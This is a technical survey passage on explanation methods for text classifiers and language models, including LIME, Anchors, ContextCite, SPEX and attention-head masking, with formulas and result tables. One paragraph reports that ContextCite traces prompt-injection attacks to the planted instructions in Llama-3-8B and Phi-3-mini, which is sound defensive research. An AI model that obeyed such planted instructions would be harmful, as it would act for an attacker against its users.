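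Their examples suggest that the top word is often much more reliable than the rest of the list. For a patient with headaches, "headaches" had a weight of 2.80, and the next five words had weights between 0.21 and 0.30. Changing "pain" to "agony" left "headaches" in first place, but "counter" and "don't" replaced "tried" and "vomiting" in the top six. When the weights are this close, the six-word cutoff is arbitrary, and small changes determine which words appear in the list.

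### Fluent rewrites instead of deletions

LIME's shortened copies are unlike the texts in the classifier's training data. This matters most when the task is to judge grammar, because nearly every copy is ungrammatical. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large language model to fill the gaps. The model must leave the unmasked words unchanged and write one fluent text for each mask. Half of the rewrites should preserve the predicted label, and half should push the prediction towards another. LIME-LLM then fits a linear formula as LIME does, but to only 20 texts.

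The evaluation covered explanations of BERT classifiers' predictions on 150 texts: 50 film-review sentences from SST-2, 50 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, and 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. The main score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a word marked by people ranks above an unmarked one; a random ranking scores 0.5. Integrated Gradients uses gradients from inside the classifier, and LLiMe is an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely.

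| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues describe these results as gains in fidelity, but agreement with human markings measures plausibility.

LIME's scores are also suspiciously low. Its score of 0.255 on CoLA is far worse than random, which suggests that the ranking was reversed. By default, the LIME package reports coefficients for class 1, which in CoLA means "acceptable", but all the test sentences were unacceptable. If the comparison used this default, the words that made a sentence unacceptable would have had negative coefficients and ranked last. Reversing the rankings would raise LIME's scores to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's. Mihaila and colleagues also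 give LIME's kernel width as 0.75, while the default for text is 25. At 0.75, LIME would give a copy of a 20-word sentence with one word missing a weight of only 0.003. The size of LIME-LLM's advantage over a correctly configured LIME is therefore uncertain.

Rewriting also changes what the coefficients mean. In the film review, deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.78, an effect of 0.12. If a rewrite that preserves the label uses "brilliant" instead, the probability might stay at 0.90, and "superb" would seem to have no effect. If a rewrite that aims for a negative label uses "dreadful", the probability might fall to 0.40, an effect of 0.50. With equal numbers of both, the average effect would be 0.25, a figure that depends on the mix of rewrites as well as on the classifier. Deletion also involves a comparison, with the text missing the word, but it makes the same comparison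 every time.

The language model can also bias the explanation toward words that usually matter. LIME-LLM preferentially masks words that are likely to be important, such as strong sentiment words, and gives the language model a target label. If the classifier relied on "ending", most rewrites would change "superb" and "wonderful", and few would test "ending". The explanation would then match human markings well but miss the classifier's real reason. With the same classifier, the SST-2 score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 wrote the texts instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty texts are also very few, since a sentence with 20 distinct words has 21 unknown coefficients, including the constant.

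Fluent rewrites may still be better for grammar, where deleting words gives little information. Testing LIME-LLM on classifiers with known features, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with LIME, would show whether it finds words that the classifier uses but people wouldn't expect.

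## Anchors: word rules with a stated precision

A LIME coefficient describes how a classifier treats a word near one text, but not how similar another text must be for the description to hold. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a network that rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient there, so a reader who applied it to a sentence with "not good" would expect the wrong prediction. They propose a rule instead: if a text contains both "not" and "bad", the network almost always predicts "positive". They call the pair of words an anchor. The rule applies only to texts that contain both words, so readers know when they can use it.

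### Precision and coverage

To test a rule, Anchors makes altered copies of the text. In the 2018 paper, it swaps words at random for others with the same part of speech, preferring similar words, so that the copies remain readable. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the text, $z$ an altered copy and $A$ the set of words in the rule, then

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\big)$$

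$$\text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ contains } A)$$

A set of words is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold (0.95 in the paper). If several sets qualify, the one with the highest coverage is best.

Suppose that Anchors makes these eight copies of "This movie is not bad" (the copies and predictions are invented):

| Altered copy | Prediction |
|---|---|
| This film is not bad | positive |
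| That novel was not bad | positive |
| This movie is not good | negative |
| This song is not dull | positive |
| This movie is very bad | negative |
| That film is so bad | negative |
| This novel is very good | positive |
| That movie is so dull | negative |

Four possible rules then have these scores:

| Words in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4/8 = 0.50 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
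| not | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| bad | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| not, bad | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Only the pair passes the threshold. Precision is a form of sufficiency, but it measures only whether the predicted class changes. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the copy still counts as a success.

### Adding one word at a time

Two successes out of two are weak evidence. A rule with a true precision of 0.80 would pass that test 64 per cent of the time. Even without a single failure, it takes 59 copies to be 95 per cent confident that the precision is at least 0.95. Testing every set of words this thoroughly would take far too many runs of the classifier, so Anchors builds the rule step by step:

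1. It starts with an empty rule and forms one candidate for each word it could add.
2. It makes copies that keep a candidate's words, runs the classifier on them, and computes an upper and a lower bound on the candidate's precision.
3. It concentrates the sampling on two candidates, the one with the best estimate so far and the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival can't be better by more than a small tolerance.
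4. If the winner's lower bound is above the threshold, the winner is an anchor. If its upper bound is below the threshold, Anchors adds another word. Otherwise it draws more copies.

In the example, this search would first choose "not" and then add "bad". It could not undo a poor first choice, so the full method keeps the ten best candidates at each step and returns the anchor with the highest coverage it finds. The search always ends because a rule containing every word of the text has a precision of 1.

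Anchors lets the user set a rule's precision, and the rule is then as long as that precision requires, whereas LIME lets the user limit the number of words directly. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model made a prediction about a person's income with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to the person's record would have reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine of the record's twelve entries. In tests reported in *ReasonX* (2026), raising the precision threshold also made anchors longer and reduced their coverage.

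The 2018 examples took a few seconds to a few minutes each. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that a single explanation can take several hours, and that the repeated queries need a lot of computation when the classifier is a large language model. Its version of the method stores short, imprecise rules from earlier texts. For a new text, it replaces the words of a stored rule with the most similar words in that text, then adds more words until the rule is precise enough. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the number of samples by 87 per cent and made the method 8.74 times as fast.

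### Do the rules hold for new inputs?

The stated precision applies to altered copies of one input, not to real data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on unseen records from three datasets of personal and loan data, with three kinds of model. When an anchor applied to a record, it gave the right prediction 93.4 to 99.7 per cent of the time on average. Average coverage ranged from 1.1 per cent, for a neural network that predicted rearrest, to 28.6 per cent. They did not run this test on text.

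Two anchors can also contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports overlapping anchors with opposite predictions for every dataset and model tested. Both anchors can still have a precision of 95 per cent, because the overlap may lie within the 5 per cent of cases where one of them is allowed to be wrong.

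Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course could use the rules. The students saw a model's predictions with explanations from LIME or Anchors, then predicted its output for new inputs, answering "I don't know" unless they were very confident. In this table, coverage is the share of inputs for which they made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that matched the model's output.

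| Task | Explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, Anchors | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Income | 2 | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Rearrest | 1 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Rearrest | 2 | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| Questions about image A | 1 | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Questions about image B | 1 | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

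Participants with anchors were rarely wrong and answered faster on every task, but they answered less often. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the approximate share of all inputs that people predicted correctly. This share was higher with LIME in every row. For income after one explanation, it was 61 per cent with LIME and 43 per cent with anchors. The advantage of anchors is that people made fewer mistakes. In the same row, people with LIME were wrong on about 28 per cent of all inputs, and people with anchors on none.

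None of these tasks involved classifying text. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations on sentences from film reviews, with 32 trained undergraduates across all their conditions. They required a prediction for every input, because letting people abstain favours very narrow explanations. They also balanced the data so that guessing the true label wouldn't help, and measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations. On text, accuracy rose by 1.7 points with Anchors and 1.0 with LIME, from an average of 62.7 per cent, but neither gain was significant. The margin of error for Anchors was 9.4 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it provides no good evidence of one.

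### Which words an exhaustive search picks

The standard Anchors software differs from the method in the 2018 paper. By default, it replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word, as *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) explains. It replaces each occurrence of a word outside the rule independently, with probability one half. The software also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage.

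Lopardo and colleagues analysed an exhaustive version of this procedure to find out which words it favours. This version tries every set of words, keeps the shortest sets with a precision of at least 0.95, and picks the most precise of those. They assumed a classifier that uses TF-IDF values, for which replacing a word with the placeholder is the same as deleting it.

Suppose the film classifier uses the formula from the discussion of LIME. Its score starts at 0.5, rises by 0.3 for each of "superb" and "wonderful", and falls by 0.2 for "thin". It predicts "positive" when the score is above 0.5. The empty rule has a precision of 0.75, because both favourable words are missing from a quarter of the copies. Keeping either word raises the precision to 1, so the anchor is one of the two, chosen at random.

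Repetition can also remove a word from the explanation. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good", and the review has "good" once and "very" $m$ times. If the rule keeps only "good", the prediction changes only when all $m$ copies of "very" disappear, so

$$\text{precision}(\{\text{good}\}) = 1 - 2^{-m}$$

This is 0.938 for $m = 4$ and 0.969 for $m = 5$. The anchor is "very, good" with four occurrences but only "good" with five, although the classifier depends on "very" equally in both cases. Lopardo and colleagues observed the same switch in most of 100 runs of the actual software.

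For linear classifiers, let $\lambda_j$ be the coefficient of word $j$, $v_j$ its inverse document frequency (high for rare words), $m_j$ the number of times it occurs in the text, and $a_j$ the number of those occurrences that the rule keeps. In a text with many distinct words, the classifier's score over the altered copies is roughly normally distributed, so

$$\text{precision}(A) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda_0 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_j \lambda_j^2 v_j^2 (m_j - a_j)}}\right)$$

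where $\lambda_0$ is the classifier's constant and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping one more occurrence of word $j$ raises the average score by $\lambda_j v_j / 2$. The search therefore takes the words with the highest $\lambda_j v_j$ first and adds more until the precision is high enough. It never includes a word that counts against the prediction.

LIME ranks words differently from Anchors because it deletes every occurrence of a word at once. If one word occurs four times and adds 0.05 to the score each time, and another occurs once and adds 0.10, LIME ranks the first word higher, while Anchors ranks the second higher.

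Lopardo and colleagues used the Jaccard index to compare the software's anchors with this predicted ranking on three sets of reviews. The average index was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDb. For predictions with a probability below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When the classifier is confident, many short rules pass the threshold and the software picks one more or less at random, so the anchor is a poor guide to which words mattered most.

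A neural network is approximately linear near a given input, so the experiments used the gradient of the network's output with respect to word $j$ in place of $\lambda_j$. With networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 for all positive predictions, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for those below 0.75. Someone with access to the gradients could therefore get a similar explanation without the search. These networks received TF-IDF values, which ignore word order, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

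### Accurate on average or accurate where it applies

LIME and Anchors measure faithfulness on different inputs. LIME minimises a surrogate's average error over a whole neighbourhood, while the precision of an anchor depends only on inputs that share the selected words. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, define both measures for sparse linear formulas. Each feature is 1 or −1, the model's output $f$ lies between −1 and 1, and $w$ is the list of coefficients, of which at most $k$ are non-zero:

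$$\text{fidelity error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\big(w \cdot z - f(z)\big)^2\right]$$

$$\text{relevance error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\big(f(z) - f(x)\big)^2 \mid w \cdot z = w \cdot x\right]$$

The condition in the second line limits the average to inputs for which the formula gives the same result as for $x$. These inputs either share the selected features of $x$ or differ from it in ways that cancel out. For a classifier with the labels −1 and 1, the relevance error is the share of these inputs whose label differs from that of $x$, so for a simple word rule it equals one minus the precision.

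The two errors can differ widely because the inputs in the second average may be rare. If a formula uses five features and each altered copy keeps each feature with probability one half, only one copy in 32 keeps all five. Even if the formula disagreed with the model on all of these copies, its fidelity error would rise by only about 0.03.

Koriche and colleagues therefore require the formula to be exactly right for the input it explains, $w \cdot x = f(x)$. They call this the anchoring constraint. The formula then gives the value $f(x)$ to every input it cannot distinguish from $x$, so the relevance error is the formula's own error on those inputs. That error can be large only if the fidelity error is large or the inputs are rare, which gives the bound

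$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

Here $\sigma$ controls how close the altered copies stay to the original. With five features, the factor is 32 at $\sigma = 0$, where each feature changes half the time, and 4.8 at $\sigma = 1$, where about a quarter of the features change. The bound works in one direction only, since a formula can have a low relevance error and still be inaccurate elsewhere in the neighbourhood, just as an anchor gives no information about texts that lack its words.

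The best two-word formula for the film classifier gave the review a score of 1.00 instead of 0.90. Constraining the formula to give exactly 0.90 lowers the best possible $R^2$ from 0.82 to 0.76.

Koriche and colleagues measured this cost on 16 datasets, all of them tables, such as census records and medical charges. None contains text. They explained a neural network's predictions for ten inputs from each dataset, with five non-zero coefficients and $\sigma = 1$. These are some of the average errors, where "anchored" means the formulas from their most exact solver:

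| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Adult (income) | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| California housing | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.038 |

The loss in fidelity ranged from none to more than a doubling of the error, but the anchored formulas had a lower relevance error on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. LIME's relevance error was typically 1.3 times as high. Results varied widely between inputs, so the size of the improvement on any one dataset is uncertain.

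LIME's formula did not match the model's output on the input being explained in any of the 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, it was off by more than 1, which is enough to put the input in the wrong class. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, LIME had a higher relevance error with 100,000 altered copies than the anchored formulas had with 100.

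## ContextCite: sparse surrogates for the answers of language models

LIME and Anchors explain a classifier's choice among a few labels. A language model that answers a question about a document has no fixed list of labels, and the document may have hundreds of sentences. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach to find the sentences in the document that led the model to a particular statement in its answer.

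### From random halves to sentence scores

Once the model has written its answer and a user has picked a statement from it, ContextCite works as follows:

1. It makes a shortened copy of the document by deleting each sentence with probability one half.
2. It gives the model this copy with the same question and computes the probability $p$ that the model would write the same statement again. The model doesn't write a new answer.
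3. It converts the probability to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. It repeats these steps for at least 32 random copies.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, using the lasso. The weights are the sentences' scores.

If $v_i$ is the mask for copy $i$ and $y_i$ the log-odds, the last step solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

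Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights every copy equally, so its formula describes the model's behaviour over all possible deletions, not just small ones. It also has no fixed limit on the number of sentences.

The surrogate predicts log-odds because a linear formula is poorly suited to probabilities. The probability of a statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a statement of 20 tokens, it is 0.12 if each token has a probability of 0.9, but one in a million if each has a probability of 0.5. Many copies would therefore give probabilities close to zero, and a linear formula could predict values below zero. Log-odds can take any value, and in these two cases they are −2.0 and −13.9. Log-odds also turn multiplication of the odds into addition. If deleting one sentence divides the odds by 10, deleting another divides them by 20, and deleting both divides them by 200, the log-odds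 fall by 2.3, 3.0 and 5.3, so the two separate effects add up to the joint effect.

### 98 sentences from 32 copies

In an example from the paper, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses 32 copies. The formula has 99 unknowns, including the constant, so infinitely many formulas fit the 32 measurements perfectly. Ordinary least squares gives no good basis for choosing among them. The lasso is biased toward formulas with few, small weights.

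Two of the 98 sentences are responsible for most of the answer. The measurements from the 32 copies form four clusters of about eight, depending on whether a copy contains both sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. Deleting both sentences lowers the log-odds by roughly the sum of their separate effects, so the linear formula fits well.

The lasso must still distinguish these two sentences from others that correlate with them by chance. About five of the other 96 sentences will match a given important sentence's pattern of presence and absence, or the opposite pattern, in at least 22 of the 32 copies. Considered alone, each of them would seem to have more than a third of the important sentence's effect. Once the formula includes the important sentence, these others explain almost nothing more, and the penalty can set their weights to zero.

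According to a result on sparse regression that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, the number of copies must grow in proportion to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ the number that matter. Doubling the document from 98 to 196 sentences raises the number of copies by only 15 per cent, but doubling $k$ doubles it. The method therefore takes little computation only if few sentences matter.

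To check this premise, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time from news articles in CNN DailyMail and Wikipedia pages in Natural Questions. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two. Even long documents often had few relevant sentences, and the lasso needed fewer copies than least squares to predict the effect of new deletions. But this count misses any sentence whose content appears elsewhere in the document, so it supports only the weaker claim that few sentences are individually necessary.

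The premise also seems to hold less well for single words. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, the formula predicted the effects of deletions less accurately. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

### Two tests by deletion

The first test deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the statement $R$ falls, where $C$ is the document and $Q$ the question:

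$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \text{top } k,\; Q)$$

This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.05 gives a drop of 2.3.

The second test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses new random copies. For each copy, it adds up the scores of the sentences that remain. It then ranks the copies once by this sum and once by the actual probability of the statement, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means that the rankings are identical.

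Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about whole Wikipedia articles (166 sentences on average), HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several documents (42 sentences), and CNN DailyMail has news articles to summarise (32 sentences). With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out (deleting one sentence at a time), average attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for a second model, Phi-3-mini. No method can beat exact leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose deletion does the most damage, but leave-one-out needs about 166 runs for an average TyDi QA article.

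Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, repeated the tests on newer models. Their comparison includes AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, introduced. These are the LDS values:

| Model | Method | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
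| Llama 3 8B | AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | ContextCite | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 8B | AttriBoT | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3 32B | ContextCite | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 32B | AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

ContextCite has the highest LDS everywhere, but Trinh and colleagues point out that this metric favours it, because ContextCite is both trained and tested on random deletions. Results on top-1 drop are less consistent. AttriBoT was far ahead on all three datasets for Qwen 3 8B, but behind on all three for Llama 3 8B. Exact leave-one-out could not have been behind on this metric, so AttriBoT's approximation of it probably worked badly for Llama.

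### Replaceable sentences and combined facts

Suppose that two sentences determine the log-odds of an answer. In one document, they state the same fact, so either is enough. In another, they state different facts, and the answer requires both. If all four combinations of the two sentences count equally and there is no penalty, the best linear formulas give these values:

| Sentences present | Either is enough: model | Formula | Both are needed: model | Formula |
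|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| One | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Neither | −4 | −2.5 | −4 | −5.5 |

Each sentence has a weight of 3 in both documents, but deleting one sentence from the full text has no effect in the first document and lowers the log-odds by 6 in the second. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone which situation applies.

Each sentence's weight shrinks as more sentences repeat the same fact. If any one of $m$ sentences is enough to produce the answer, each has a weight of $6/2^{m-1}$, which is 0.375 for five sentences. All five then look unimportant, although the answer depends entirely on the fact they share. Even with two such sentences, leave-one-out gives each a score of zero.

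In one of the paper's HotpotQA examples, the question is which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama-3-8B answers "Steven Wilson". ContextCite gives a score of 1.82 to the sentence that identifies the album as his, 1.79 to the one with its release date, and 1.46 to the one that mentions King Crimson. These choices are sensible, but the scores don't show that the question requires all three facts together.

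Repeated facts are common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (*One Fact, Many Places*, 2026) examined questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. In one benchmark, 19.5 per cent of the questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the places that the benchmark's annotators had marked. When the researchers masked only the marked places for these questions, four models still gave 76 to 94 per cent of their correct answers. When they masked every copy they had found, the models gave 20 to 53 per cent. Each model's figures come from only 25 to 32 questions, but the difference is large. The researchers also found that attribution by deletion splits the credit among copies, as in the example.

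Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to have trouble with repeated information. They recommend setting aside a few shortened copies to check the formula's predictions before trusting its scores.

### Adding terms for combinations

A more accurate surrogate can include terms for groups of sentences or words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the formula

$$\hat{f}(S) = \sum_{T \in \mathcal{K}} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

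where $S$ is the set of parts that remain, $\mathcal{K}$ is a small collection of groups, and $F(T)$ is the coefficient of group $T$. A term changes sign whenever one member of its group disappears. In the two-sentence example, each single sentence has a coefficient of −1.5 in both documents, but the pair has −1.5 if either sentence is enough and +1.5 if both are needed. One extra term therefore separates the two cases.

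Finding the right groups is difficult because a text with 100 parts has about 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients of many groups add up in a known way. If only one coefficient in such a sum is large, systematic changes to the masks flip its sign in a pattern that identifies the group. SPEX reads this pattern with an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals. This takes about 20,000 runs of the model instead of a search through all the groups.

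On long inputs, SPEX predicted the output for randomly masked texts up to 20 per cent better than methods that score each part separately. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three that SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human annotations are flat lists, whereas SPEX produces combinations. Agreement with such a list supports the choice of sentences but does not confirm that the model combined them as SPEX describes.

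Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80 per cent of the subgroups formed by removing one member from a strong group were also among the strongest terms. ProxySPEX fits a sequence of small decision trees to the outputs for random masks, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones (gradient boosting). It then converts the trees into the formula above and keeps the largest coefficients.

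ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a lasso with single terms. The lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew because it had no terms for combinations. At the experiments' settings, however, ProxySPEX would require about 1,300 to 5,200 runs for a 98-sentence document, compared with ContextCite's 32. Its explanations are also much longer, with about 200 coefficients for the film reviews and image captions that Butler and colleagues examined. They acknowledge that combinations are harder to interpret than separate scores, and that the trees do worse when a large group matters but its subgroups don't.

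### Cheaper attributions

Even 32 runs can be too many, since ContextCite needs many times as much computation to produce an answer with an explanation as a model needs to produce the answer alone. But the runs can happen in parallel, and ContextCite can use the same runs to explain every statement in an answer.

AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, combines several ways to speed up leave-one-out. It saves the model's intermediate results for the text before a deleted sentence and reuses them, which removes about half the computation. It can also delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most. In a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping two paragraphs replaces 100 sentence deletions with 10 paragraph deletions and 20 sentence deletions. A small model can also score the sources (the parts of the document being tested) in place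 of a large model from the same family. Half of the sources, selected with the small model, still contained 90 per cent of the important ones.

Together, these steps can be more than 300 times as fast as ordinary leave-one-out, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer. But AttriBoT aims to reproduce leave-one-out, which misses repeated facts. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, deleting either one has little effect, so AttriBoT may discard both before it tests their sentences. A small model used in place of the large one may also need a sentence whose content the large model can supply without it.

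Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, make most of the runs in advance. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head a coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores a sentence by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to sentence $s$ while the model writes the statement. AT2 learns the coefficients by predicting the effects of random deletions in 2,000 training examples, with 32 deletions for each. This costs about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 answers. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

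AT2 performed about as well as separate surrogates fitted with many deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Some heads evidently carry useful information that is lost in the average. Results were similar when the training examples came from a general set of instructions instead of the task being tested. However, AT2's explanations are not sparse, because ordinary attention gives every sentence some weight. AT2 therefore ranks the sentences but doesn't determine which to leave out.

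### Causing an answer and supporting it

All these methods try to identify the sentences that caused a statement, which may not be the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, while a citation system that looks for supporting sentences would find none.

This makes ContextCite useful for finding instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the planted text received the highest score. In two sets of about 20 attacks on Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90 and 85 per cent. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. Phi-3-mini still refused when Cohen-Wang and colleagues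 removed the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

Conversely, a sentence can support a statement without causing it, because the model had already learned the fact in training. In a TyDi QA example, Llama-3-8B correctly names the political party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, but the highest score for any sentence is 0.039. The score doesn't show whether the model learned the answer in training or the article mentions the party so often that no single sentence matters.

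Trinh and colleagues studied the effect of prior knowledge by training models on cybersecurity texts and then supplying passages from those texts as context. ContextCite's scores tended to fall after the training, and its rankings before and after had an overlap of only 0.39 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful, but whether they are depends on what the scores should measure. If training lets a model answer without a passage, a low score correctly predicts that deleting the passage will change little. The score doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant or fails to support the answer.

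*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether attribution scores can show if a claim came from the supplied passages or from the model's memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 deletions scored 0.507 and leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims, while guessing scores 0.5. The confidence interval for ContextCite runs from 0.413 to 0.605, so the result doesn't show which method is better, but neither is useful for this purpose. Extra deletions may not help, because a model that can produce the same claim from memory will do so after a deletion, whichever passage it used the first time. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about a document that contains two copies of a fact. Deleting either or both can show whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

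## Hard-concrete masks on attention heads and connections

Deleting sentences or words can show what an answer depends on, but not which parts of the network produce it. A transformer relies largely on attention heads, units in each layer that copy information between positions in the text. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, a running total for each position that all later components take as input. Researchers have put masks on heads, weights and the connections between components, mostly using the hard concrete distribution of Louizos and colleagues.

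### Which heads a translation model needs

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied transformers that translate from English. The encoder, which processes the English sentence, has six layers of eight heads each. The researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate and added to the translation loss a penalty on the expected number of open gates.

The gates are the same for every sentence, and nearly all of them ended up either almost always open or almost always closed, so the closed heads could be deleted. For English-to-Russian translation, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 on its 0-to-100 scale of overlap with human translations. On film and television subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

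Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had found three kinds of specialised head. Positional heads attend to the previous or next word, syntactic heads link words such as a verb and its object, and one head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. The best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for always choosing the most common relative position. A model pruned to 17 heads still had heads for all of these functions, and pruning removed the positional and syntactic heads last.

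However, Voita and colleagues started from a trained model and continued to train the encoder together with the gates, so the remaining heads could change too. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that the functions of deleted heads could not move there. Functions could still move within the encoder, and as fewer heads remained, some positional heads began to track syntax too. The result shows that ten heads can be enough for translation after this further training, but the original model may have relied on more.

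### Frozen weights and a random control

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) left BERT's weights unchanged and searched for a part of the model that could do a linguistic task. Researchers usually test whether BERT contains grammatical information with a probe, a small classifier trained on its internal vectors, but a probe with enough parameters may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead trained masks on BERT's weights, plus a final layer that produces the labels. One mask can cover a single weight, a neuron or a whole matrix. Their main experiments masked neurons, which takes about 55,000 masks, compared with 42 million for single weights.

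As a control, they repeated the search after resetting BERT's encoder to random weights, and again after also resetting its word vectors. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random encoder | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
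| Sentence structure | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

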